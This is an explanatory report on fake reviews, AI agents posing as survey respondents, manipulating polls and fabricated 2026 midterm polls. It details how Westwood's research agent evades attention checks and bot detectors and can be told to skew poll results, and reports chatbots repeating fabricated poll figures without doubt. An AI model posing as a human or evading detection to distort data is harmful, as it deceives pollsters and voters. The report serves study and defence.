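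The timing of a review can also suggest that it is fake, so sellers ask recruits to wait ten days before posting, to make it look as if they have used the product. Sellers also withhold the direct link, because a stream of buyers arriving from the same place would expose the campaign, and they accept only people with a history of reviews. AI-run accounts could follow such instructions more consistently than people do, but on Amazon each account would still need a way to pay and a delivery address.

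A text classifier can check a review as soon as it arrives. Looking for products that share reviewers works regardless of what the reviews say, but only after a pattern has built up, and the false rating stays visible until then.

### Verified purchases, weighting and removal

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they can verify purchases. Verification raises the price of a fake review from cents to dollars. But Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label shows only that the reviewer bought the product on Amazon, and the reviewers recruited on Facebook had done that. Among reviews of the products in He and colleagues' sample, 98 per cent of those Amazon later deleted had the label, compared with 96 per cent of those it kept.

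A site can give some reviews more weight than others instead of taking a plain mean. Giving more weight to verified purchases fails for the reason just given. Giving more weight to recent reviews keeps the rating up to date if a product gets worse, but loses the protection of a long record. If only the latest 20 reviews count, about six fakes would raise the product with 2,000 reviews to 4.3, instead of 858. The distortion would also disappear sooner, once 20 more honest reviews had come in.

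A site can make ratings based on few reviews harder to manipulate by including imaginary reviews, set at the site-wide average, when it calculates each product's rating. With 50 of these at 4.0, the 20-review product would need 30 fake reviews instead of nine to reach the same rating. But this also lowers the ratings of good new products. One whose first 20 honest reviews average 4.8 would show only 4.2, which gives its seller a reason to buy reviews.

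Fake reviews are mostly removed too late. Amazon deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed, and it seems to have chosen well, since the great majority had five stars. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days and the average one for more than 100, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. Deletion also didn't undo the products' gain in search position. He and colleagues suggest pushing offenders down the search results as an extra penalty. Sites could also label fake reviews and leave them up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found in laboratory experiments that this can increase trust in a site.

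It isn't clear how much a site gains by doing more to stop fake reviews, and one estimate for Amazon is weak evidence either way because it changed sign between drafts. In a 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it removed fake reviews, and more if it didn't tell shoppers, because they would still distrust the ratings. In the revised version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) find instead that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, though they still identify limits to a platform's incentive to police them.

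### The law on fake reviews

In the United States, a rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. The rule also covers AI-generated reviews and star ratings without text, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) sets out the six practices it prohibits:

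- creating, buying or publishing fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative
- posting reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
- running a supposedly independent review site for one's own products
- suppressing bad reviews, by intimidation or by presenting a selection as complete
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and views

For more than a year, the FTC showed little sign of enforcing the rule. Its first step came on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name (Crowell & Moring, *Keeping it Real*, 2025). On the same day, the agency set aside a 2024 consent order involving Rytr, citing President Trump's executive order on AI (Forster and Pung, *FTC Updates*, 2026). Rytr had allegedly marketed an AI tool for generating consumer reviews (DLA Piper, 2025). Businesses that post such reviews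 can still face penalties under the rule.

A first case under the rule followed in April 2026, against TruHeight, a seller of supplements that were supposed to make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees posing as customers wrote several thousand five-star reviews on its website, and that bots used fake profiles to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. If 2,000 such reviews each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $106 million. The FTC's final order imposed a $4 million judgment and suspended all but $750,000 because the company and its two owners couldn't pay the rest. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair firms and posting five-star reviews for them.

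In November 2026, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to a much larger settlement of $100 million over allegations about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. Shein did not admit liability. The order forbids it from suppressing negative reviews. Suppression takes fewer entries to move an average rating than any other method, and it needs neither fake accounts nor AI.

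The sellers in the Facebook groups are harder to reach. A study by He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70 per cent of their products, and 84 per cent of those products came from sellers in China. British and EU law deals with this partly by putting duties on whoever publishes the reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires sites to take reasonable steps to keep them off, with fines of up to 10 per cent of global turnover. Since May 2022, EU rules have banned commissioning false reviews and have barred traders from presenting reviews as coming from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. A regulator can enforce these duties against a shopping site even when it can't identify the seller who paid for the reviews.

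## AI programs that answer opinion surveys

Most online polls, like most review pages, collect answers only from people who chose to take part. The pollster pays for access to an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often after seeing an advert that promised a reward. Members typically earn a dollar or two for each survey they finish.

Pollsters use opt-in panels because finding people at random is slow and expensive. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* reports that fewer people now respond and that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than 80 per cent of political polls used opt-in samples by 2020. Pew, a polling organisation, also judged 4 to 7 per cent of opt-in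 respondents to be bogus.

Bogus respondents were distorting polls before AI became a concern. In December 2023, a poll for The Economist found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The finding made international news but was almost certainly wrong, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

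A synthetic respondent is an AI agent that answers a survey while posing as a person. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in *PNAS* in November 2025. For each run, a program draws a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, using probabilities based on census estimates. The language model then receives each question together with the persona and all its earlier answers, which keeps the answers consistent. One 88-year-old persona reported having three children, and later said it spent no time at children's sports because its own children had grown up. Another part of the system enters the answers at a human pace.

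The instructions were about 500 words long and gave no advice on particular questions. Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini for most of the work and repeated some tasks across nine models from companies including Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Newer models are now more capable than all of these. The full analysis covers 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions.

The best-known result concerns attention checks, questions that pollsters include to catch bots and careless people. The agent answered 20 of them as each of 300 personas and failed only ten of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. At least 290 of the personas therefore made no errors. The agent also never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. When a question asked for something few people can do, such as reciting the Constitution, it nearly always declined to try.

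It was worse at resembling the public. None of the personas under 30 owned a home, while 94 per cent of those over 65 did. Westwood claims only that the answers get past existing filters, not that they match real distributions. To save time, he generated most of the data directly from the language model, without the part that operates the web page. He demonstrated the complete system on standard survey software, but the 99.8 per cent measures the quality of the answers, not how long such an agent would last in a commercial panel.

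### Reversing a poll with 16 answers

Adding one instruction made the agent partisan. It chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028 97 per cent of the time when told to favour the Republicans and 1 per cent of the time when told to favour the Democrats, compared with 38 per cent without either instruction. The personas still reported their own party affiliation much as before, so the sample would still look politically balanced.

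Westwood then calculated how many such answers would have put the other candidate ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents, and between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough. This result comes from arithmetic, and nobody added false answers to the actual polls.

Suppose a poll of 1,500 people has 750 for candidate A, 735 for B and 15 undecided. A leads by 15 people, or one point. Sixteen added answers for B make it 751 to 750. In general, turning a lead of *m* into a lead of *d* for the other side, in a poll of *n* people, takes

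*k* = *n* × (*m* + *d*) / (1 − *d*)

false answers. Giving B a five-point lead would take 95.

The model costs about five cents per completed survey, so 16 fake responses cost 80 cents. A typical survey pays $1.50 per response, so the manipulator would also collect $24 from the panel. Someone faking survey responses can therefore profit from each one, whereas an Amazon seller loses about $19 on each fake review.

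A careful reader would treat a one-point lead as a tie whichever candidate had it, and reversing the lead may not change anyone's vote. Westwood estimates that pushing the new leader outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 answers, but he appears to use the margin for a single candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as wide, and exceeding it would take roughly 90 to 140 answers.

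Before publishing results, pollsters weight the answers so that groups such as young adults count in proportion to their share of the population, and some set quotas for each group. These practices don't reliably protect against false answers, and both can help a manipulator who picks the right personas.

| How the poll treats the false answers | Number needed to reverse the one-point lead |
|---|---|
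| Every answer counts once | 16 |
| The personas belong to a scarce group whose answers count double | 8 |
| The personas belong to an over-represented group whose answers count half | 31 |
| The poll fixes the number of Democrats, and each fake poses as a Democrat who will vote Republican | 8 |

In the last row, A is the Democrat. Each fake takes the place of a real Democrat, so A loses a supporter and B gains one. Eight defectors among several hundred Democrats wouldn't look odd.

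Averaging polls helps more, because it dilutes an attack on any one of them. To move an average of ten polls by one point through a single poll, a manipulator has to move that poll by ten points, which takes about 167 false answers in a sample of 1,500 and produces an obvious outlier. Spreading the false answers across several polls works better. In a simulation by Westwood, adding fewer than 30 false answers to each of five polls out of ten made a narrow lead in the average look like a tie. Thirty answers move a poll of 1,500 by only about two points, which is within ordinary sampling error.

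This assumes that the agents get into the sample. Prolific, a panel widely used by researchers, has about 102,000 active members in the United States (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). If a pollster drew 1,500 members at random, the manipulator would need nearly 1,100 fake accounts to expect 16 of them to be selected. Creating and maintaining those accounts is much harder than answering the questions.

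### How common AI respondents are

Critics of the *PNAS* paper focus on this gap. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) say the paper conflates three things: people who ask a chatbot for help, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain an identity in a panel without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second kind. Panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's devices and behaviour over time, so an agent that passes one survey might still be detected over fifty. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

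Studies of live survey panels have mostly found few AI agents. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Agents made up 1 per cent or less of respondents on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, where the figure was 11 to 16 per cent. Even there, the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripted bots. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the team ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. CloudResearch has since detected its first fully autonomous agents, at under 0.1 per cent of traffic. Most were easy to catch, but Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, calls a handful "genuinely impressive".

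Both of these low counts come from companies that sell survey panels, and they include only the agents that the companies' detectors caught. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study of ten platforms and supplied the detector. In testing, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But four of the five test agents were commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the fifth was Prolific's own, so the test can't show how many agents built by a determined outsider would evade the detector. Westwood also objects that Prolific hasn't let external researchers examine the tool.

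Other tests have produced much higher figures. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents failed AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, with Prolific lowest and MTurk near the top. But 2.4 per cent of people tested in person also failed. As with detectors of AI-written reviews, the estimate depends heavily on how often the tests wrongly flag people as AI. If the tests catch every agent, a 6 per cent failure rate means that 3.7 per cent of respondents are agents, assuming people online fail as often as those tested in person. If people online fail 6 per cent of the time, none of the respondents are agents.

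There is some reason to expect more mistakes online, where people who struggle with a survey's language may well fail a test designed to separate fluent humans from machines. Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated MTurk accounts with a record of poor data, which many researchers had taken for bots. When shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96 per cent of these respondents gave the Indian English name, and video interviews confirmed that people were behind the accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey-taking that this work uncovered.

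Odd patterns in the data can also be too weak to show that AI agents took part. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that unusual response times in one of their Prolific datasets pointed to bots. They have since accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that the response times weren't enough to establish this.

Sehgal and colleagues measured help from chatbots more directly, by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members who used it at least weekly to 712,930 survey submissions. About 68 per cent of the members had used ChatGPT on a survey, but it contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions, with no detectable rise in over three years. Five per cent of members accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The gap between how many members had used ChatGPT and how many submissions it contributed to helps explain why so many people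 say yes when surveys ask if they have ever used AI, such as the 34 per cent in one Prolific sample that Westwood cites.

The method avoids the problems of detectors, but it probably misses people who run large numbers of fake accounts, since they are unlikely to donate their chat histories. It also missed other AI services, which most of the members used. Prolific may also have unusually few AI-assisted answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a smaller study of 250 people, found that under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific were AI-assisted, compared with over 80 per cent on MTurk. It found no agents operating a browser.

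The evidence suggests that agents are rare on the better panels. This eases concern about industrial-scale fraud more than concern about a single close poll, because 16 false answers in 1,516 also come to about 1 per cent. None of these counts distinguishes agents used to collect the reward from agents used to shift a result.

### Fraud for payment and fraud to shift a result

Someone who cheats for money usually doesn't care what the poll finds. Suppose 5 per cent of respondents pick at random between two candidates, one of whom leads by one point among the other respondents. The published lead shrinks to 0.95 points. If the same 5 per cent all back the candidate who is behind, the poll shows that candidate ahead by about four points.

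People who rush through surveys for money tend to say yes, perhaps because a yes often qualifies them for more paid surveys. If 5 per cent of respondents say yes to everything, a belief that 1 per cent of the public holds appears to have about 6 per cent support, while one that half the public holds rises only to 52.5 per cent. This is why opt-in polls make their largest errors on rare beliefs, such as Holocaust denial. Bogus respondents also tend to say they voted for the winner. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing them from a 2024 post-election survey slightly worsened its estimate of the vote. The sample already had too many Democrats, and the bogus respondents had partly offset this by claiming to have voted for Trump.

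If people who fake survey answers for payment used AI, their answers would be less random, because many fake respondents would share one model's leanings. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's agent preferred the Democratic candidate for 2028 by 56 per cent to 38. In an evenly divided electorate, a sample with 5 per cent of such agents would show the Democrat almost a point ahead. In an experiment about military strikes, the agent usually guessed the researchers' hypothesis. Its support for a strike was 34 points higher when the target wasn't a democracy, compared with about 9 points among people.

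Westwood notes that the CIA has used polls to manipulate foreign elections. An actor like that wouldn't need the reward and could run each account slowly and carefully, so limits on how many surveys a member can take would do little to stop it.

### Defences and what they cost

Trap questions are inexpensive and catch careless humans well. Mercer tested them on 11,114 opt-in respondents, 10 per cent of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Before screening, 7 per cent answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions. Removing everyone who fell for any of four traps cut this to 1 per cent. But Westwood's agent made no mistakes on questions of this kind, so traps are little use against a capable model.

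How well an identity check works depends on who agrees to it. Mercer also tried keeping only respondents whose name and address matched a register of voters. This discarded 64 per cent of the sample and raised the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7 per cent to 12 per cent. About half of respondents had declined to give their details, and they were more honest on average than those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched the register, possibly someone else's.

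CloudResearch's Connect panel asks members for a government ID and a matching selfie. CloudResearch acknowledges that stolen identities or compromised accounts could still get through, but they are much harder to obtain in bulk. Members give up some privacy, which matters most in surveys on sensitive subjects. The check also can't stop a verified member from using an AI to answer the survey.

Efforts to detect AI use are moving from single answers to a respondent's whole record. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted surveys, finds that AI use leaves patterns across a person's full set of answers as well as within individual ones. Prolific's older detector for AI-written text covers only open-ended questions, yet Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple choice or other fixed formats.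 They recommend combining evidence on each panel member across many surveys. Payment can also be refused for assisted submissions, but researchers approved and paid for 99.6 per cent of them, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

Choosing respondents at random also protects a poll, because manipulators can't volunteer. The Pew Research Center draws home addresses from a national list and invites people by letter. Each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 per survey. Pew vice president Courtney Kennedy points out in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* that a member who had AI answer everything would make about $22 a month. Five bot accounts that each took 200 one-dollar surveys a day on opt-in panels would make $30,000 a month.

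Paying 1,500 respondents $11 each costs $16,500, compared with $2,250 at $1.50 each, and the letters and follow-up are extra. Random selection also doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because most people decline. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent for a June 2026 survey, which accounts for everyone who refused to join the panel or dropped out.

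Telephone polls have the same protection if the pollster dials numbers at random, because an AI could answer a phone but can't arrange to be called. These polls need interviewers and many calls to get each response. Face-to-face interviews are the hardest to fake and generally the most expensive, because someone has to travel to each home.

The cheapest opt-in samples may cost more once low-quality respondents are excluded. In the study of ten platforms, a respondent who met a 90 per cent quality threshold cost $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. These figures come from Bradley (2026), the chief executive of Prolific, which recruits its own members. A pollster could also run a small random sample alongside a large opt-in one and look for discrepancies, an approach that the research company SSRS has explored.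 This should catch large errors such as the Holocaust result. But a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of more than four points, so comparing the headline figures wouldn't reveal 16 false answers.

### Openly simulated polls

Some companies now ask a language model how people would answer a survey instead of asking people, which practitioners call silicon sampling. This isn't fraud if the publisher discloses it, although a reader who sees the figure second-hand may mistake it for a poll result. The figure also isn't an aggregate signal in the usual sense, because no members of the public supplied the answers.

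Simulated polls do best on questions that pollsters have already asked many times. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared a simulated poll with a real one. The simulated poll was within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 races, simulated polls missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight, which published both comparisons, sells surveys of real people.

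*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from the Pew Research Center's own tests. Simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Westwood's personas had a similar fault, since none of those under 30 owned a home. Too little disagreement within a group makes a simulated poll misleading, but it could also help a panel spot synthetic respondents, at least until their operators learn to add more variety.

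## Fabricated polls in the 2026 US midterm elections

Someone who invents a whole poll can choose any result and needs no respondents, only a campaign, newsroom or poll tracker willing to repeat the figures. Slipping false answers into a genuine poll is harder, because it requires accounts that pass the panel's checks, and honest respondents dilute every false answer. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, two organisations posing as polling firms invented whole polls. Median Strategies lasted little more than a week in August, and Wedgewood Polls lasted from June to October.

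### Median Strategies

Median Strategies posted at least three invented polls on social media, covering Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Nevada's race for governor and the Los Angeles mayoral election. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* that the Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger. The Bass campaign shared it as a sign that she was "gaining momentum", and the California Post covered it. Median admitted inventing the polls on 17 August, after a Los Angeles Times reporter asked to speak to its pollster. It called them a "short-term social experiment".

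The major independent trackers, which list and average polls, had left Median out. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, a site founded by former FiveThirtyEight staff, noticed that Median's polls came without basic information such as who ran the firm. Median didn't answer their questions. FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, told the Associated Press that her screening could still fail if a fabricator gave plausible answers. Wedgewood, which had been publishing since June, was already giving plausible answers.

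Checking polls against the election result would have been a poor way to spot the fakes. According to The Federalist's *Pollster That Put Francesca Hong, Karen Bass In Lead*, Median's Wisconsin poll gave Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley, who went on to win the primary. But Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that genuine polls also had Crowley far behind.

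### Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood began with a poll of a Senate primary in Louisiana, then covered some of the year's closest races. The New York Times listed 15 of its surveys, and another tracker, Decision Desk HQ, later removed 17. EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Newsweek, The Hill, Breitbart and other outlets also published Wedgewood's figures. The forecaster Nate Silver took midterm polls from the Times feed and didn't usually screen them again, so Wedgewood's surveys entered his model too.

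The trackers had asked Wedgewood questions. Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, reports that the firm told the Times who its pollsters were, how they drew and weighted their samples, and who paid. FiftyPlusOne received two names and confirmed that one belonged to someone with polling experience. These checks may not have been enough, because Talking Points Memo's *New Developments in the Expanding “Wedgewood” Polling Scandal!* raises the possibility that the people behind the firm were impersonating others. If so, checking a real person's career would not show who was writing the emails.

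Wedgewood also raised money from the public. The head of data science at the tracker VoteHub donated some of his own money to help fund a Nebraska poll, which Wedgewood maintains was its one genuine survey. Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls* points out that collecting donations for a fake poll could be fraud, which gives the firm a reason to say this one was real.

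RealClearPolitics never listed Wedgewood. Its director of polling aggregation told Clement (2026, *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*) that the firm had no track record, no staff directory, no social media history and a website that looked like a placeholder. These simple checks worked better than detailed questions about methods, probably because a fabricator can copy a methods statement more easily than it can build a public history. The same checks would also turn away honest newcomers. It isn't unusual for a pollster to leave an established firm, start another and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation.

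### How FiftyPlusOne tested the raw data

FiftyPlusOne had received tips about Wedgewood before, but in October a source supplied evidence. The site was also wary of Wedgewood's newest poll, which showed the Republican senator in Mississippi only four points ahead. The poll came out hours after a prominent forecaster moved the race from "Safe Republican" to "Likely Republican". *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) describes what the site did next.

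They asked for the raw data, which Wedgewood sent on 15 October. The file held 511 supposed interviews from Pollfish, a company that recruits survey respondents online. FiftyPlusOne then paid Pollfish $900 for its own survey of 600 people about the same race, only to see what a genuine Pollfish file looks like.

| Feature of the raw data | FiftyPlusOne's survey | Wedgewood's file |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black respondents before weighting | 48% and 48% | 67% and 31% |
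| Respondent numbers | Nine or ten digits, about half with a hyphen in front | All nine digits, no hyphens |
| Transaction numbers | Rise with the time of completion | Unrelated to the time of completion |

The racial makeup of Wedgewood's sample was suspiciously close to that of Mississippi, which is roughly 60 per cent white and 37 per cent Black. Opt-in samples seldom match a population so closely without quotas, and Wedgewood said it hadn't used any.

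The weighting pointed the same way. A poll's design effect measures how much precision it loses by counting some respondents more heavily than others. With weights *w* and *n* respondents, the usual approximation is

design effect = *n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)².

The design effect equals 1 if every respondent has the same weight. Dividing the sample size by it gives the number of equally weighted respondents who would provide the same precision. Wedgewood's design effect was 1.18, so its 511 respondents were equivalent to about 433. The Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, had a design effect of 2.4 among confirmed voters in 2024, which would make 511 respondents equivalent to only 213. A low design effect doesn't prove fraud, because a lucky or carefully managed sample can also have one.

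The identification numbers were much stronger evidence. Pollfish gives each respondent a permanent number, and about half of the numbers in FiftyPlusOne's file began with a hyphen. If each respondent has an even chance of a hyphen, the probability that none of 511 respondents has one is (1/2)⁵¹¹, or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴. According to EconoTimes, FiftyPlusOne made a similar estimate for the digits and put the chance that all 511 numbers would have nine digits at less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰.

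Such figures assume that Pollfish exports every file in the same format. An ordinary change of format would be far more likely than a coincidence on that scale, so it was important that FiftyPlusOne also checked with Pollfish and against data from another Pollfish customer. Both checks confirmed the pattern.

The transaction numbers were even harder to explain. They appear to be a running count of all interviews on the platform, so later interviews should have higher numbers, but in Wedgewood's file the order of the numbers was unrelated to the recorded times.

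When FiftyPlusOne asked for comment, Wedgewood posted a statement on X on 20 October admitting that it had invented the vast majority of its data. It too claimed to have been running an experiment.

Raw data gives a fabricator many more details to get wrong than published results do, but earlier investigators had only the published results. Weissman (2014) describes a 2009 case in which a blog reported that the last digits of percentages published by the pollster Strategic Vision were unexpectedly uneven. Critics replied that the digits in genuine polls needn't be uniform either. Weissman and a colleague then used Fourier analysis, which looks for regular patterns in the frequencies, and found that the results were odd even without assuming uniform digits.

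### Whether AI helped

It is unknown whether AI helped to fabricate either firm's figures. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) presents Median as part of an "AI-enabled flood" of fabricated content. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter and podcast by FiftyPlusOne's G. Elliott Morris, argues that AI tools make it trivial to fake a poll's paperwork and detailed tables. Neither source establishes whether Median or Wedgewood used AI.

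Fabricating a poll doesn't require AI. The firm Research 2000 faked a daily tracker of President Obama's approval for more than a year before being caught in 2010. A short conventional program could have produced Wedgewood's rows of nine-digit numbers. AI could have saved more labour on Wedgewood's correspondence, in which it had to answer detailed questions about sampling and weighting, but there is no public evidence that it used AI for either task.

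### Chatbots that repeated the figures

AI systems helped spread the polls. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good was monitoring what seven AI services told voters about 63 competitive races. Between 24 July and 20 October, it collected 151,872 answers to common questions from Google's autocomplete. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of these answers, concerning 15 of the races, quoted a Wedgewood poll.

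Microsoft's Copilot quoted Wedgewood most often, in 298 answers, followed by ChatGPT with 258 and Claude with 147. Perplexity quoted it in 79, ordinary Google Search in 41, Google's AI Mode in 33 and Gemini in 13.

The 869 answers are about one in 175 of the total. By comparison, Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 5.1 per cent of answers in an October sample contained a clear factual error. The one-in-175 figure understates the problem because many of the questions were about candidates' policies or backgrounds, where a poll would be out of place, and Wedgewood hadn't polled most of the races. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey. None of those the researchers reviewed included any doubts about the pollster.

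None of the collected citations led to Wedgewood's own website. The answers cited poll trackers instead, most often 270toWin (481 answers) and Pollsmax (465). FiftyPlusOne appeared in 97. These citations don't always show where a chatbot found the number. For example, 261 answers cited RealClearPolling, the polling site of RealClearPolitics, which says it never carried Wedgewood. An answer can cite several pages, and some must have been cited for other reasons.

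Until Wedgewood confessed, the chatbots were accurately repeating what respectable sites had published. The count ends on the day of the confession, so it does not show how quickly they stopped afterwards, which would be more telling. The project planned to continue through election day and publish a final report on more than 300,000 answers.

The count also comes from researchers' test questions, so it doesn't show how many voters saw the figures. About half of American adults report using chatbots, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), so the potential audience is large. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disputed parts of the project's wider findings about election answers.

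### Whether prediction markets followed

The best evidence on prediction markets comes from Median's Los Angeles poll. On Kalshi, one of the two leading platforms, the price of a contract that would pay $1 on a Bass win rose from about 63 cents to about 65 within fifteen minutes of Median's post. On Polymarket, the other, Peoples and colleagues found that roughly 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts in Bass's favour six minutes after the post, which was unusual because a typical trade in that market that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls produced no discernible movement.

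A Kalshi spokesman said that "the markets barely reacted at all" and called election markets a filter for misinformation. Kalshi has an interest in promoting this interpretation. The price did move only slightly, but that doesn't show that traders recognised the poll as fake. They might have reacted just as little to a genuine poll from an unknown firm, or they might already have expected Bass to be ahead.

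A two-cent move also offers little profit. Someone who bought 1,000 contracts at 63 cents before the post and sold them at 65 would have made $20 before fees. Median said that nobody involved had traded on the races it covered. People familiar with the accounts told NPR that neither platform had found such trades by the 21-year-old behind the firm. Wedgewood's motives are less clear. Talking Points Memo suspects a mixture of politics and betting but calls this a hunch.

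### Effects on voters, donors and coverage

Wedgewood's clearest alleged victim is Mallory McMorrow, who sought the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan. In late June, a Wedgewood poll put her support in single digits. She said donations then dried up and reporters hounded her with calls to drop out, which she did before the primary. "It killed us," she wrote in a post quoted by eNCA's *'Fake' pollsters hit US midterms* (2026).

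Her account is plausible, since polls influence campaign spending and guide fundraisers, as Greenwood (2026) notes in *Fake Surveys and Big Misses*. But nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of the fake poll from other reasons a struggling campaign might lose donors. Diana Mutz's 1995 study of presidential primaries, *Effects of Horse-Race Coverage on Campaign Coffers*, suggests that donors react differently to such news. Some candidates raised more when they seemed to be gaining, and others when their supporters thought the candidate was under threat.

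McMorrow's complaint is about donors and reporters. Polls might also affect voters directly, by drawing them towards the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or behind (an underdog effect). Sibylle Hardmeier's 2008 review, *The Effects of Published Polls on Citizens*, found more support for bandwagon effects, though they were generally small.

A natural experiment in France produced much larger effects. Until a reform in 2005, people in some French overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the mainland result. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimated that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to back the winner. An exit poll that leaves little doubt about the result is a far stronger signal than a Wedgewood survey, so these estimates are closer to an upper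 limit on such a survey's effect than a forecast of it.

Ordinary polls seem to have much less effect on turnout. During the 2010 elections for US governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed some voters a poll with a close race and others a poll with a wide gap. In *One in a Million* (2020), they report that the polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the election was but didn't affect whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. A fake poll could therefore change beliefs without changing the result.

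A fabricated poll could backfire. In Levine and Palfrey's laboratory elections (*The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, 2007), participants on the smaller side voted at higher rates than those on the larger side. If real voters behave the same way, a false lead might bring out the opponent's supporters.

One fake poll among many has little effect on voters who look only at averages. Silver said that removing Wedgewood left his averages and forecasts basically unchanged. But in Mississippi, Wedgewood's poll appeared to be the only one since August, so there were almost no recent polls to dilute it. Fabricators have the most influence in races that real pollsters neglect, where there are also the fewest genuine results to check a fake against.

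### What the poll trackers changed

The Times, FiftyPlusOne and the Silver Bulletin (Silver's newsletter) all removed Wedgewood's polls. Removing polls corrects an average immediately, but this happened about four months after the first poll, too late for anyone who had already stopped donating to a campaign because of them.

FiftyPlusOne already had a policy, set out in August, of listing only polls it could verify came from scientific and ethical research. After Wedgewood, it said it would screen firms more vigorously, including by meeting pollsters in person or by video call and possibly by reviewing their raw data. The Times did not directly answer Clement's question about changes to its own vetting.

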